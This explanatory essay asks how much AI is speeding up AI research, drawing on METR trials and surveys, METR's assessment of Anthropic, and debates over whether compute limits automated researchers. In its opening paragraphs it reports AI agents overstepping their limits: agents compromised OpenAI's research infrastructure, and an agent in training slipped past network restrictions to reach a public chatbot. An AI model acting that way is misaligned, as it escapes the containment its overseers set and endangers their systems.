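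Developers sometimes choose to wait, and faster programming does not directly shorten those delays. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure and shut down the service that let models run code during training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August while smaller runs tested the safeguards.

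A second pause began after an agent in training found a gap in the network restrictions on September 20 and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and done more security tests. OpenAI dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. The two pauses took up about 25 of the 73 days from July 20 to October 1.

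Other research continued during the pauses, so development lost fewer than 25 days. In August, OpenAI also limited its Astra models to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power for these models fell by 59% in the workloads it analysed, but increases for other models made up for about 85% of the drop. Research on a smaller model may still produce methods that later improve the larger one.

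OpenAI has since made some delays a regular part of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, argues that developers should be required to have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, divides the process into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. The review before internal deployment matters most for self-improvement, because a new model cannot do the company's everyday research until it passes. The later review mainly delays release to customers, as when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the model had become more persistent, and that the company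 had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour.

How far AI could shorten such delays depends on what ends them. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that companies should take as long as they need to meet a safety standard rather than wait for a fixed period, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. AI that designs and runs better tests can shorten a pause that ends when tests succeed, but it could not shorten a fixed waiting period. OpenAI is already working on having its models continuously attack its own defences.

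Suppose a model takes twelve months to develop, including one month of review. If everything except the review became ten times faster, development would take 2.1 months, and the review would account for almost half of it. Speeding up the other work further could never bring the total below one month. But the faster that work became, the more a company could gain on its competitors by shortening the review.

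## How much has AI already sped up AI development?

People who say that AI has sped up AI development can mean any of four things: that AI shortens the time it takes to write a piece of code, that it makes a person's work more valuable, that it speeds up research so a company finds better training methods sooner, or that it makes the models' capabilities grow faster.

AI can make coding much faster without speeding up AI development nearly as much. METR gives the example of researchers who use AI to build an interactive dashboard for their data. If this takes an hour instead of a day, they have coded it about eight times as fast. But their work is hardly more valuable if the project didn't need a dashboard. Even valuable work may not speed up research much if the next experiment has to wait for chips. Research is also only one source of better models, because companies train them with more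 computing power each year.

### Faster coding

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. For each task in the developers' own projects, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (METR, 2025), but the developers thought AI had shortened them by about 20%.

METR also had an AI agent attempt a few of the tasks alone. Its code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed manual review. Repairing such code can take longer than writing it from scratch, which may explain part of the slowdown.

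The tools in that trial are now out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial's data as unreliable. Many more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), some participants also left tasks out of the trial because they expected AI to speed them up.

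Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is. Suppose AI makes half of a developer's tasks three times as fast and doesn't affect the rest. If the developer withholds those tasks from the trial, the trial shows no speedup. Many developers also run several agents at once, which makes it hard to time a task. Someone who does three tasks in parallel and finishes them in three hours seems to have spent three hours on each.

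METR concludes that recent models do speed developers up, unlike those of early 2025. The trial gives no reliable figure for how much.

### More valuable work

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers, academics and founders, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. One question was how long the person would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI. Another was how many copies of the person, all working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace them.

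METR had expected speed to rise more than value, because people take on tasks that AI makes quick but that matter less. Even the lower figures for value may be too high. The median respondent put the gain in value in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's first trial, which was running at that time, found a slowdown. The results could both be right, since the trial covered experts working on code they knew well and the survey covered many kinds of work. But developers in the trial overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average, and the survey's respondents could easily be making the same mistake.

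METR's own employees, who know about that mistake, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI.

AI companies' own surveys have similar problems. Anthropic polled fewer than 20 people for each of two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In a review of the company's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the survey's sample size and wording and thought the results provided little evidence about overall risk. METR also suspects that Anthropic's employees estimate how much longer their current tasks would take without AI. This method would count time saved on tasks that nobody would have done without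 AI, such as a day saved on building an optional dashboard.

### Why doubling progress takes more than doubling research speed

Developers make models more capable by training them with more computing power and by finding methods that use it more efficiently. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by software efficiency, so if computing power grows at rate c and software efficiency grows at rate s, effective compute grows at rate c + s.

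To double the total rate while c stays the same, software progress has to rise from s to 2s + c, which is 2 + c/s times its old rate. Software progress therefore has to triple if it contributed half of the total, or become 2.5 times as fast if it contributed two thirds. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches the same range of 2.5 to 3. If better training data also contributes to progress and its growth rate stays the same, software has to speed up even more.

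Software progress also speeds up by less than researchers do, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and research compute (the computing power for experiments) are equally important, so software progress grows with the square root of labour when research compute stays fixed. The table applies this model to different speedups, treating a doubling of researchers' speed as a doubling of labour.

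| Speedup of researchers | Speedup of software progress | Total speedup if software was half of progress | Total speedup if software was two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 6.25 | 2.5 | 1.75 | 2 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

Researchers who work twice as fast therefore speed up total progress by only 20–30%. To double the pace of progress, they would have to work 6 to 9 times as fast. These figures depend on how much computing power matters. With Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, which uses an exponent of 0.55 instead of 0.5, the range is about 5 to 7 times.

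Cotra thinks the requirement is higher, perhaps tenfold, because ideas get harder to find. In the past, hiring and growth in computing power roughly made up for this. A company that progresses twice as fast uses up the easy ideas twice as fast, but it still hires people at about the old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more to maintain the new pace.

Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain but notes that Anthropic's staff have informally reported a similar speedup in their own work, about twelvefold. Those reports are weak support, because METR has found self-reported speedups unreliable.

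### Has capability growth sped up?

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* tested for acceleration across the industry. It used four measures: Epoch's index of many benchmarks, METR's time horizons, a combined mathematics score and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a specific date, and compared how well each predicted the next six months.

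Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. A pair of straight lines fit the other three best, one for models trained to reason at length before answering and one for other models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. But several curves that keep getting steeper fit individual measures about as well, so Epoch could not determine whether progress had moved to a faster steady rate or was still accelerating.

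The measures on which progress sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models on automatically checked answers. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, which gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools, possibly because developers have not trained models much for such conditions. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change harder to detect.

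The first reasoning models appeared in 2024, when coding agents could do much less than they can now. A new training method can therefore double the pace of progress without AI doing much of the research, so faster progress alone doesn't show that AI has begun to improve itself.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from August 12 to October 29. They conducted about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power for training, headcount and the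 use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and compared the AECI's growth since October 2025 with its growth between March 2024 and October 2025. On Epoch's own scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) has 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) has 150.

| Analysis | Recent growth relative to earlier growth |
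|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The main estimate is that Anthropic made almost as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the old rate. The low end of the range is almost no speedup.

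METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Chan and Huamani (2026) write in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly. METR estimated how fast scores on well-specified tasks rise. Scores can rise twice as fast if new models arrive in half the time or if each model improves more on the last, so the estimate doesn't show that development time has halved.

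METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as it was, then without AI it would be about 1.2 times as fast. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, but it is confident that faster growth in training compute was not one of them. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

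According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent Anthropic from speeding up further over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this finding because Anthropic removed the details of bottlenecks from the published version.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements and forecasts. Anthropic said the details could help other developers speed up. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Seeing all the evidence might not settle the question, because METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it.

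The assessment had other limits. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's unreleased models or internal systems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that "most", but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought a doubling was likely.

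### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises it, the company meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with automation as a plausible cause.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A confidential version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was slightly below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration factor of 1.97.

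In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of July 15 were low, but thought these models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, so it would have been better to describe the result as "about two" than to say the threshold had not yet been crossed.

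In early November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, the company said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The claim is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

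METR and the policy also use different baselines for current progress. METR used average growth from March 2024 to October 2025, a period it notes may have been unusually slow. If Anthropic had already sustained faster progress without much help from AI, twice the average rate would be less than twice its best earlier rate.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

The simplest objection is that the AECI could overstate progress on open-ended work and understate it on the hardest well-specified tasks. The AECI covers tasks with clear answers, on which models are strongest, and METR is uncertain how well its results apply to other work. Anthropic's models are also close to the top score on many of the benchmarks, which leaves a better model little room to score higher and makes improvement look slower than it is.

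The blogger nostalgebraist replies to the assessment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* and offers another explanation. OpenAI's progress became about twice as fast in 2024, around the time reasoning models were introduced. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025, but it did so by a similar factor. If AI assistance had added a second doubling, the best models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. The data show only one doubling at each company, so Anthropic's may be the result of large-scale reasoning training arriving later.

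METR agrees that other factors probably mattered in late 2025, but claims that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued. That is plausible because the gains from a new method should eventually shrink. But OpenAI's progress also stayed at its new rate after 2024, at first without much help from agents, so a year of steady progress at Anthropic is not enough to show that AI is responsible. METR's further reasons are redacted.

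The estimate also depends heavily on Claude Mythos Preview, which was a large step up from Anthropic's earlier models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the scores of publicly available models could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models in METR's data fit that explanation poorly, because their scores kept rising quickly after the jump. Including recent internal releases raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

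In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a commenter called dprkay redrew METR's chart to allow for both a jump and a steeper line. The steeper line rises at 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier rate, depending on when it starts. dprkay guesses that Anthropic's progress was about 1.5 times as fast as before for much of 2026 and has only recently become twice as fast, but the data are too sparse to show this clearly.

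Anthropic credited people with the jump. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company wrote that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". It had interviewed the people involved, who had worked with an earlier, less capable generation of models. AI could still be the main cause of the progress since then, but an estimate of AI's contribution that includes the jump may count some of the earlier human work as AI's.

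Hiring may have helped as well. According to dprkay, two of the eleven Anthropic researchers METR quoted named hiring as one of the main causes. But hiring alone would not speed up a company that had always grown at the same rate, unless it started hiring faster or finding better people.

These estimates should also be consistent with other evidence of how much AI speeds up researchers. If AI caused 80% of the increase in the main estimate, Anthropic's researchers would have to be about four to six times as fast as without AI, according to the formula behind the first table. Kwa (2026) used the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic to estimate that their speedup was about 2.5 in the second quarter. The lower estimate with all developers included requires a speedup of only 2.2 to 2.7, which matches Kwa's figure. The main estimate could still be right, because newer models may have sped researchers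 up a great deal since the spring. But an acceleration of around 1.5 times fits the evidence from code and surveys better than a doubling.

The remaining objection is that extra computing power explains much of the acceleration. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's model, in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the combined effect on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying METR's 80% by this share makes AI labour responsible for about 44% of the acceleration, in line with Tadepalli's conclusion that its share is below half.

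METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in research compute. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) assumes that only labour accelerated, and therefore takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest claims that a shortage of chips would cancel out the benefit of more labour, though shortages could still slow progress later. If Tadepalli is right that Anthropic also greatly increased its research compute, the doubling is much weaker evidence about what AI researchers could achieve without more chips.

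## Would a shortage of computing power hold back automated researchers?

If AI systems could do all the research at an AI company without anyone prompting or checking them, the company could add researchers as quickly as it could start new copies. But the copies would still need chips to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. By contrast, the share of OpenAI's research compute used to run models for internal coding grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026.

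Experiments already use most of the computing power for AI research. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models. The other 90% went to experiments, including training runs that did not directly produce a released model. Automated researchers would also run on chips, so a company with a fixed stock would have to divide it between the researchers and their experiments.

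### Complements and substitutes

Bakers and ovens are complements. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker may help keep it full, but a tenth baker would have little to do. Gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes, because a bakery can replace one kind with the other and bake just as much bread.

Research labour and computing power could be substitutes or complements. A good researcher may learn as much from one well-chosen experiment as a careless researcher learns from ten, in which case labour replaces computing power. But once every experiment is designed as well as it can be, the next discovery may require another run, and more researchers won't help without the computing power for it.

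Economists often describe such cases with a formula that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (αL^ρ + (1−α)K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, L is research labour and K is the compute for experiments, all relative to today, so L and K both start at 1. The parameter α sets how much labour matters compared with compute at today's mix, and ρ (rho) sets how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are perfect substitutes and their contributions add up. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = L^α · K^(1−α), the form that Cotra and Greenblatt use. Below 0, labour and compute are complements in the sense that each limits what the other can achieve.

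When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. At ρ = −0.5, for example, a millionfold increase in labour multiplies L^ρ by 1,000,000^(−0.5) = 0.001. In the limit, only the compute term remains, so Y can never exceed (1−α)^(1/ρ) · K. With α = 0.5 and K = 1, this ceiling is 2⁵ = 32 times today's pace at ρ = −0.2, and 2² = 4 times at ρ = −0.5. The table shows how quickly progress approaches the ceiling as labour grows.

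| ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | 100,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

A ceiling can still allow very fast progress. At 32 times today's pace, a year's worth of software progress would take 11 days, and at 4 times it would take three months. The ceiling is proportional to K, so doubling the chips for experiments doubles it, and moving half of them to run more researchers halves it. But the pace may not stay near the ceiling for long. If ideas get harder to find, progress slows once extra labour can no longer make up for it.

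Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, applies this formula to AI research. Economists' estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15, which implies a maximum speedup of roughly 2 to 100 times. One study of American manufacturing implies a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were like manufacturing, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could speed up software progress only about sixfold.

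### Evidence from what AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the relationship for AI research itself. They collected figures on staff, wages, chip rental prices and training compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

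They assumed that a company buys whichever mix of researchers and compute gets it the most research for its money. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the decade, so how companies changed their mix should show how easily compute replaces labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company will use σ% more compute per researcher. This σ is the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1−ρ), which Kwa also used for code and other research work. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

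Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58 when they counted raw compute, a value that makes labour and compute strong substitutes and removes the ceiling. When they instead counted "near-frontier" experiments, whose size grows with the company's largest models, they got −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

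A simplified example shows how the same purchases can support both answers. If the price of computing falls tenfold while wages stay the same, and a company responds by using 100 times as much compute per researcher, then σ is 2, because 100 is 10 squared.

Now suppose the company's largest models also grew 100-fold. A near-frontier experiment needs 100 times as much compute, and each unit of compute costs a tenth as much, so the experiment costs ten times as much as before. The company still runs the same number of these experiments per researcher. It has not replaced experiments with labour despite the higher cost, so σ is 0.

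The answer therefore depends on whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models. One result favours the version in which they must. Adding the size of the training runs to the equation completely changed the estimate of σ, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure.

However, the data for that version are weak. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio they took from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. A different but constant ratio wouldn't affect the estimate much, but a ratio that changed over the decade could make it badly wrong.

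The estimate from raw compute is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute costs. A σ of 0.89 makes labour and compute weak complements, with a ceiling of about 325 times today's pace when α is 0.5. Growing companies also don't always buy the ideal mix of labour and compute, since they may be unable to hire good researchers or get chips as quickly as they want.

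### Do discoveries on small models carry over?

If researchers can find better methods on small models and use them on large ones, they can run many small experiments with a fixed stock of chips. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest essay for Epoch AI, Josephson treats this possibility as a key point of disagreement about a software intelligence explosion, in which better software alone keeps accelerating AI progress.

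Some important methods show little benefit in small tests. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), a podcast with Davidson and James Tillman, gives two examples: the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and mixture of experts, which lets a model use only some of its weights for each token. An automated researcher with little computing power could test an idea like these, see little gain and discard it.

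Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms for the main training stage improve efficiency 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold a year in the largest ones. Over five years, these rates compound to about 8-fold and 98-fold. Someone who trained only small models would therefore miss most of the progress at the largest scale.

They illustrate the extreme case with the formula C = min(A, T) · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. With T at 100, raising A from 10 to 100 increases capability tenfold. Raising A further, to 1,000, changes nothing until the company gets more chips. In this case, even a huge number of brilliant automated researchers would soon run out of useful things to discover.

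But past progress may have depended on scale because companies had more compute every year, which gave their researchers good reason to look for methods that would use it. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work on small models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) calls the argument for a compute bottleneck suggestive but the evidence shaky, and suggests that automated researchers might find ways around the problem.

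### Estimates from AI researchers

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that their company had 30 digital copies of each employee that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast. This would increase research labour 900-fold. In this scenario, the copies had their own chips, and compute for experiments and training kept growing at its usual rate.

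Most of the researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that experiments were already queuing for chips, so more labour would not bring an enormous speedup. The table converts their answers into speedups. Each column covers a different amount of progress, measured by how long it would take without automation.

| Researcher | 3–5 years of progress | 10 years | 30 years or more |
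|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 times as fast | 2–2.5 | 3 |
| Second | 3.3 | – | – |
| Third | – | – | 20 |
| Fourth | 10 | 2.5–3.3 | – |
| Fifth | 3 | 5–10 | – |

All these speedups are far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour, but they differ greatly from one another. With L = 900 and α = 0.5, a speedup of 2 corresponds to a ρ of about −1, and a speedup of 20 to about −0.07. These values of ρ span most of the range that economists and Davidson disagree about.

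Much of the disagreement was about how many experiments companies waste. The third researcher thought running experiments at a smaller scale whenever possible would make the experimental part of a project ten times faster, but the first expected a gain of only 5%. Estimates of the gain from eliminating bugs ranged from 5% to fivefold. Companies usually remove bugs in small tests before starting a large run, so perfect code would save more time on small experiments than on large ones.

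The researchers also mentioned work that needs little compute. One pointed out that fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for particular tasks, is limited more by talent than by chips. Another suggested that companies would have many of the copies earn money to buy more chips.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, all from their own professional networks, and think these people's views best represent researchers who expect fast progress. The interviews also took place before coding agents were common. But the interviewees knew from experience what had delayed their projects, so their agreement about experiments is more informative than their guesses about the total speedup.

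### Davidson's case for a high ceiling

Davidson thinks estimates from the wider economy overstate how much a shortage of compute would hold back automated researchers. The studies behind those estimates typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. An intelligence explosion would increase labour by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula anywhere near that range.

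The studies also measure the effect of giving a factory more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Davidson mentions a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast. AI researchers also have ways to save compute that have no counterpart in a washing-machine factory, such as testing an idea on a smaller model or stopping an experiment early once its result is clear.

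The estimates tend to be closer to ρ = 0 over longer periods, because firms find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Reorganising a factory might take decades, but Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks. They could also choose whichever route to better AI needs the least compute, such as better training data or better tools for agents, so a shortage of compute would stop them only if it limited every route.

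Davidson also argues that compute matters only because it lets researchers run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Automated researchers would therefore be able to run more experiments as they improved the algorithms, even without new chips.

This works only if researchers can test their ideas on models much less capable than the largest ones. If they need models close to that level, and better algorithms also make the largest models more capable, they can't run any more experiments than before. A company could avoid this for a while by keeping its models at the same level of ability and making them run on less computing power. It would then have many more copies of the same automated researcher, and could later use them to develop a smarter one.

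Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run fewer near-frontier experiments than a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. One response to his note was that the number of these experiments may have fallen across the industry but not at each company. A company that raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million can still use half of its budget for hundreds of experiments, each costing a thousandth as much as the full model. Its progress would not show that it could do without those experiments.

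Some readers thought Davidson had conceded too much to the sceptics. Labour and compute play the same role in the formula, so at a negative ρ, adding compute without adding labour could also speed up research only up to a limit. One reader estimated that the compute for AI experiments had grown about 100-million-fold since 2012, while the number of people doing leading AI research had grown perhaps a thousandfold or somewhat more. If ρ were −0.5 and the two had been in balance in 2012, labour would now be so scarce that doubling the compute would speed up research by less than 0.2%, which would hardly justify the billions that companies spend on chips.

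Davidson accepted that this makes a strongly negative ρ less likely for raw compute. He thought it was a weaker objection to the version that counts near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed far less. In that version, companies have to buy more chips every year just to run as many experiments as before, and they have done so.

Another argument from the discussion applies to both versions. A company with OpenAI's chips would presumably make progress much more slowly than OpenAI if its employees thought ten times more slowly and none were better than OpenAI's median technical employee. It would be a strange coincidence if better and faster researchers helped this much up to the present human level but stopped helping just above it. A defender of a low ceiling can answer that companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips until neither is clearly the bottleneck, so today's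 balance is less of a coincidence than it seems.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He expects that, in this range, compute would hardly slow an explosion until labour had grown about 100,000-fold. The formula suggests compute would matter sooner. With 1,000 times today's labour, progress is 32 times as fast at ρ = 0 but only 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2. In 2025, he put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10–40%. He defined such an explosion as a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute within a year without more hardware.

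### An experiment that could settle it

The most direct test would be to give research teams random amounts of labour and compute and measure each team's progress. Cunningham and colleagues propose this but note that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI agents in place of human researchers. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

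The survey probably would not be precise enough to tell values of ρ apart. With α = 0.5, doubling labour speeds up research by 41% if ρ is 0 and by 37% if it is −0.5, and no manager can guess the effect that accurately. With 100 times as much labour, research would be 10 times as fast if ρ is 0 and 3.3 times as fast if it is −0.5, a difference an experiment could easily detect. No company can hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could start 100 times as many agents, so the version with AI labour may also be the most informative.

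The recent acceleration at Anthropic is weak evidence about ρ for the same reason. Kwa guesses that AI will double the overall pace of AI development roughly when it makes researchers 3.5 times as fast. For that increase in labour, the formula gives a speedup of 1.9 at ρ = 0 and 1.7 at ρ = −0.5. METR's estimate of the acceleration is far too uncertain to distinguish between these two speedups.

A good trial would also have to check whether the winning methods still worked on the largest models, which takes more compute than most universities or nonprofits have. AI companies could run such a trial, and their records of past experiments at many scales would also help answer the question. Davidson and Tillman discuss the case for making such data public.

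In 2025, Whitfill and Wu said they planned to run randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, still called the 2025 results inconclusive and listed the trial among the data they would like companies to provide. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), which presents an economic model, also leaves the role of experimental compute to future research.

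Several smaller studies have tested AI research agents with different amounts of compute. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) repeated eight research tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent on much faster chips. The average review score of the resulting papers fell slightly, from 4.51 to 4.26, and the study concluded that poor experimental design was what limited the agent. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents usually stopped improving after about nine hours and then used much of their extra compute on retries and similar experiments.

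Other results suggest that compute does help. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), coding agents that used more of their compute budget tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.55 across 312 runs, with each agent and model compared only with itself. But the agents chose how much compute to use, so those whose search was going well may have continued longer.

*AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a formula for the best way to divide a fixed number of GPU-hours between more agents and longer runs. The best number of agents grows with the square root of the budget, so with four times the budget, it is best to run twice as many agents, each for twice as long. In this setup, every extra agent gets its own GPU time, so the result can't show what extra agents would achieve with the same chips.

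The agents in all four studies were still far from replacing a company's researchers. An agent that designs poor experiments gains little from faster chips. If agents learn to design experiments as well as the best researchers, they will be able to make much better use of extra compute, so a shortage will hold them back more.

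## Do faster AI researchers help more than additional ones?

In the simplest formulas for research labour, doubling a researcher's thinking speed is equivalent to adding a second researcher. But speed and the number of researchers can have very different effects on how long a project takes.

Suppose a project needs twenty rounds of research. In each round, a researcher thinks for two weeks and then runs an experiment for one week, and the result determines what to think about next. The project takes 60 weeks. A researcher who thinks 100 times as fast needs about three and a half hours of thought per round, so the project takes 20.4 weeks. Experiments take up 20 of those weeks, so even instant thinking would save only another 0.4 weeks.

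A hundred researchers who think at the original speed still need about 60 weeks if they can't divide up the thinking. But they can explore 100 ideas in each round and continue with the best one. If this doubled the progress per round, the project would need ten rounds, or 30 weeks. The project might also need 100 experiments per round, which a company short of chips could not run.

While a one-week experiment runs, the fast researcher can also do as much thinking as an ordinary researcher does in 100 weeks, enough to prepare 50 ideas. In principle, it can do the work of all 100 ordinary researchers one after another, but they cannot speed up a single chain of thought. If the fast researcher cost no more to run than the 100 ordinary ones, it would be the better choice.

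But a faster copy needs more hardware per token. The 128 chips that Davies and colleagues modelled can run one copy of a model at 776 tokens per second or about 12,000 copies at 28 tokens per second each. The single copy is 28 times as fast, but the 12,000 copies together write over 400 times as much. One way to compare them is to assume that N copies do as much research as one copy running N^λ times as fast, with λ (lambda) between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.4, the 12,000 copies match one running 43 times as fast, so they do more research than the fast copy. If λ is 0.3, they match one running only 17 times as fast, so the fast copy does more.

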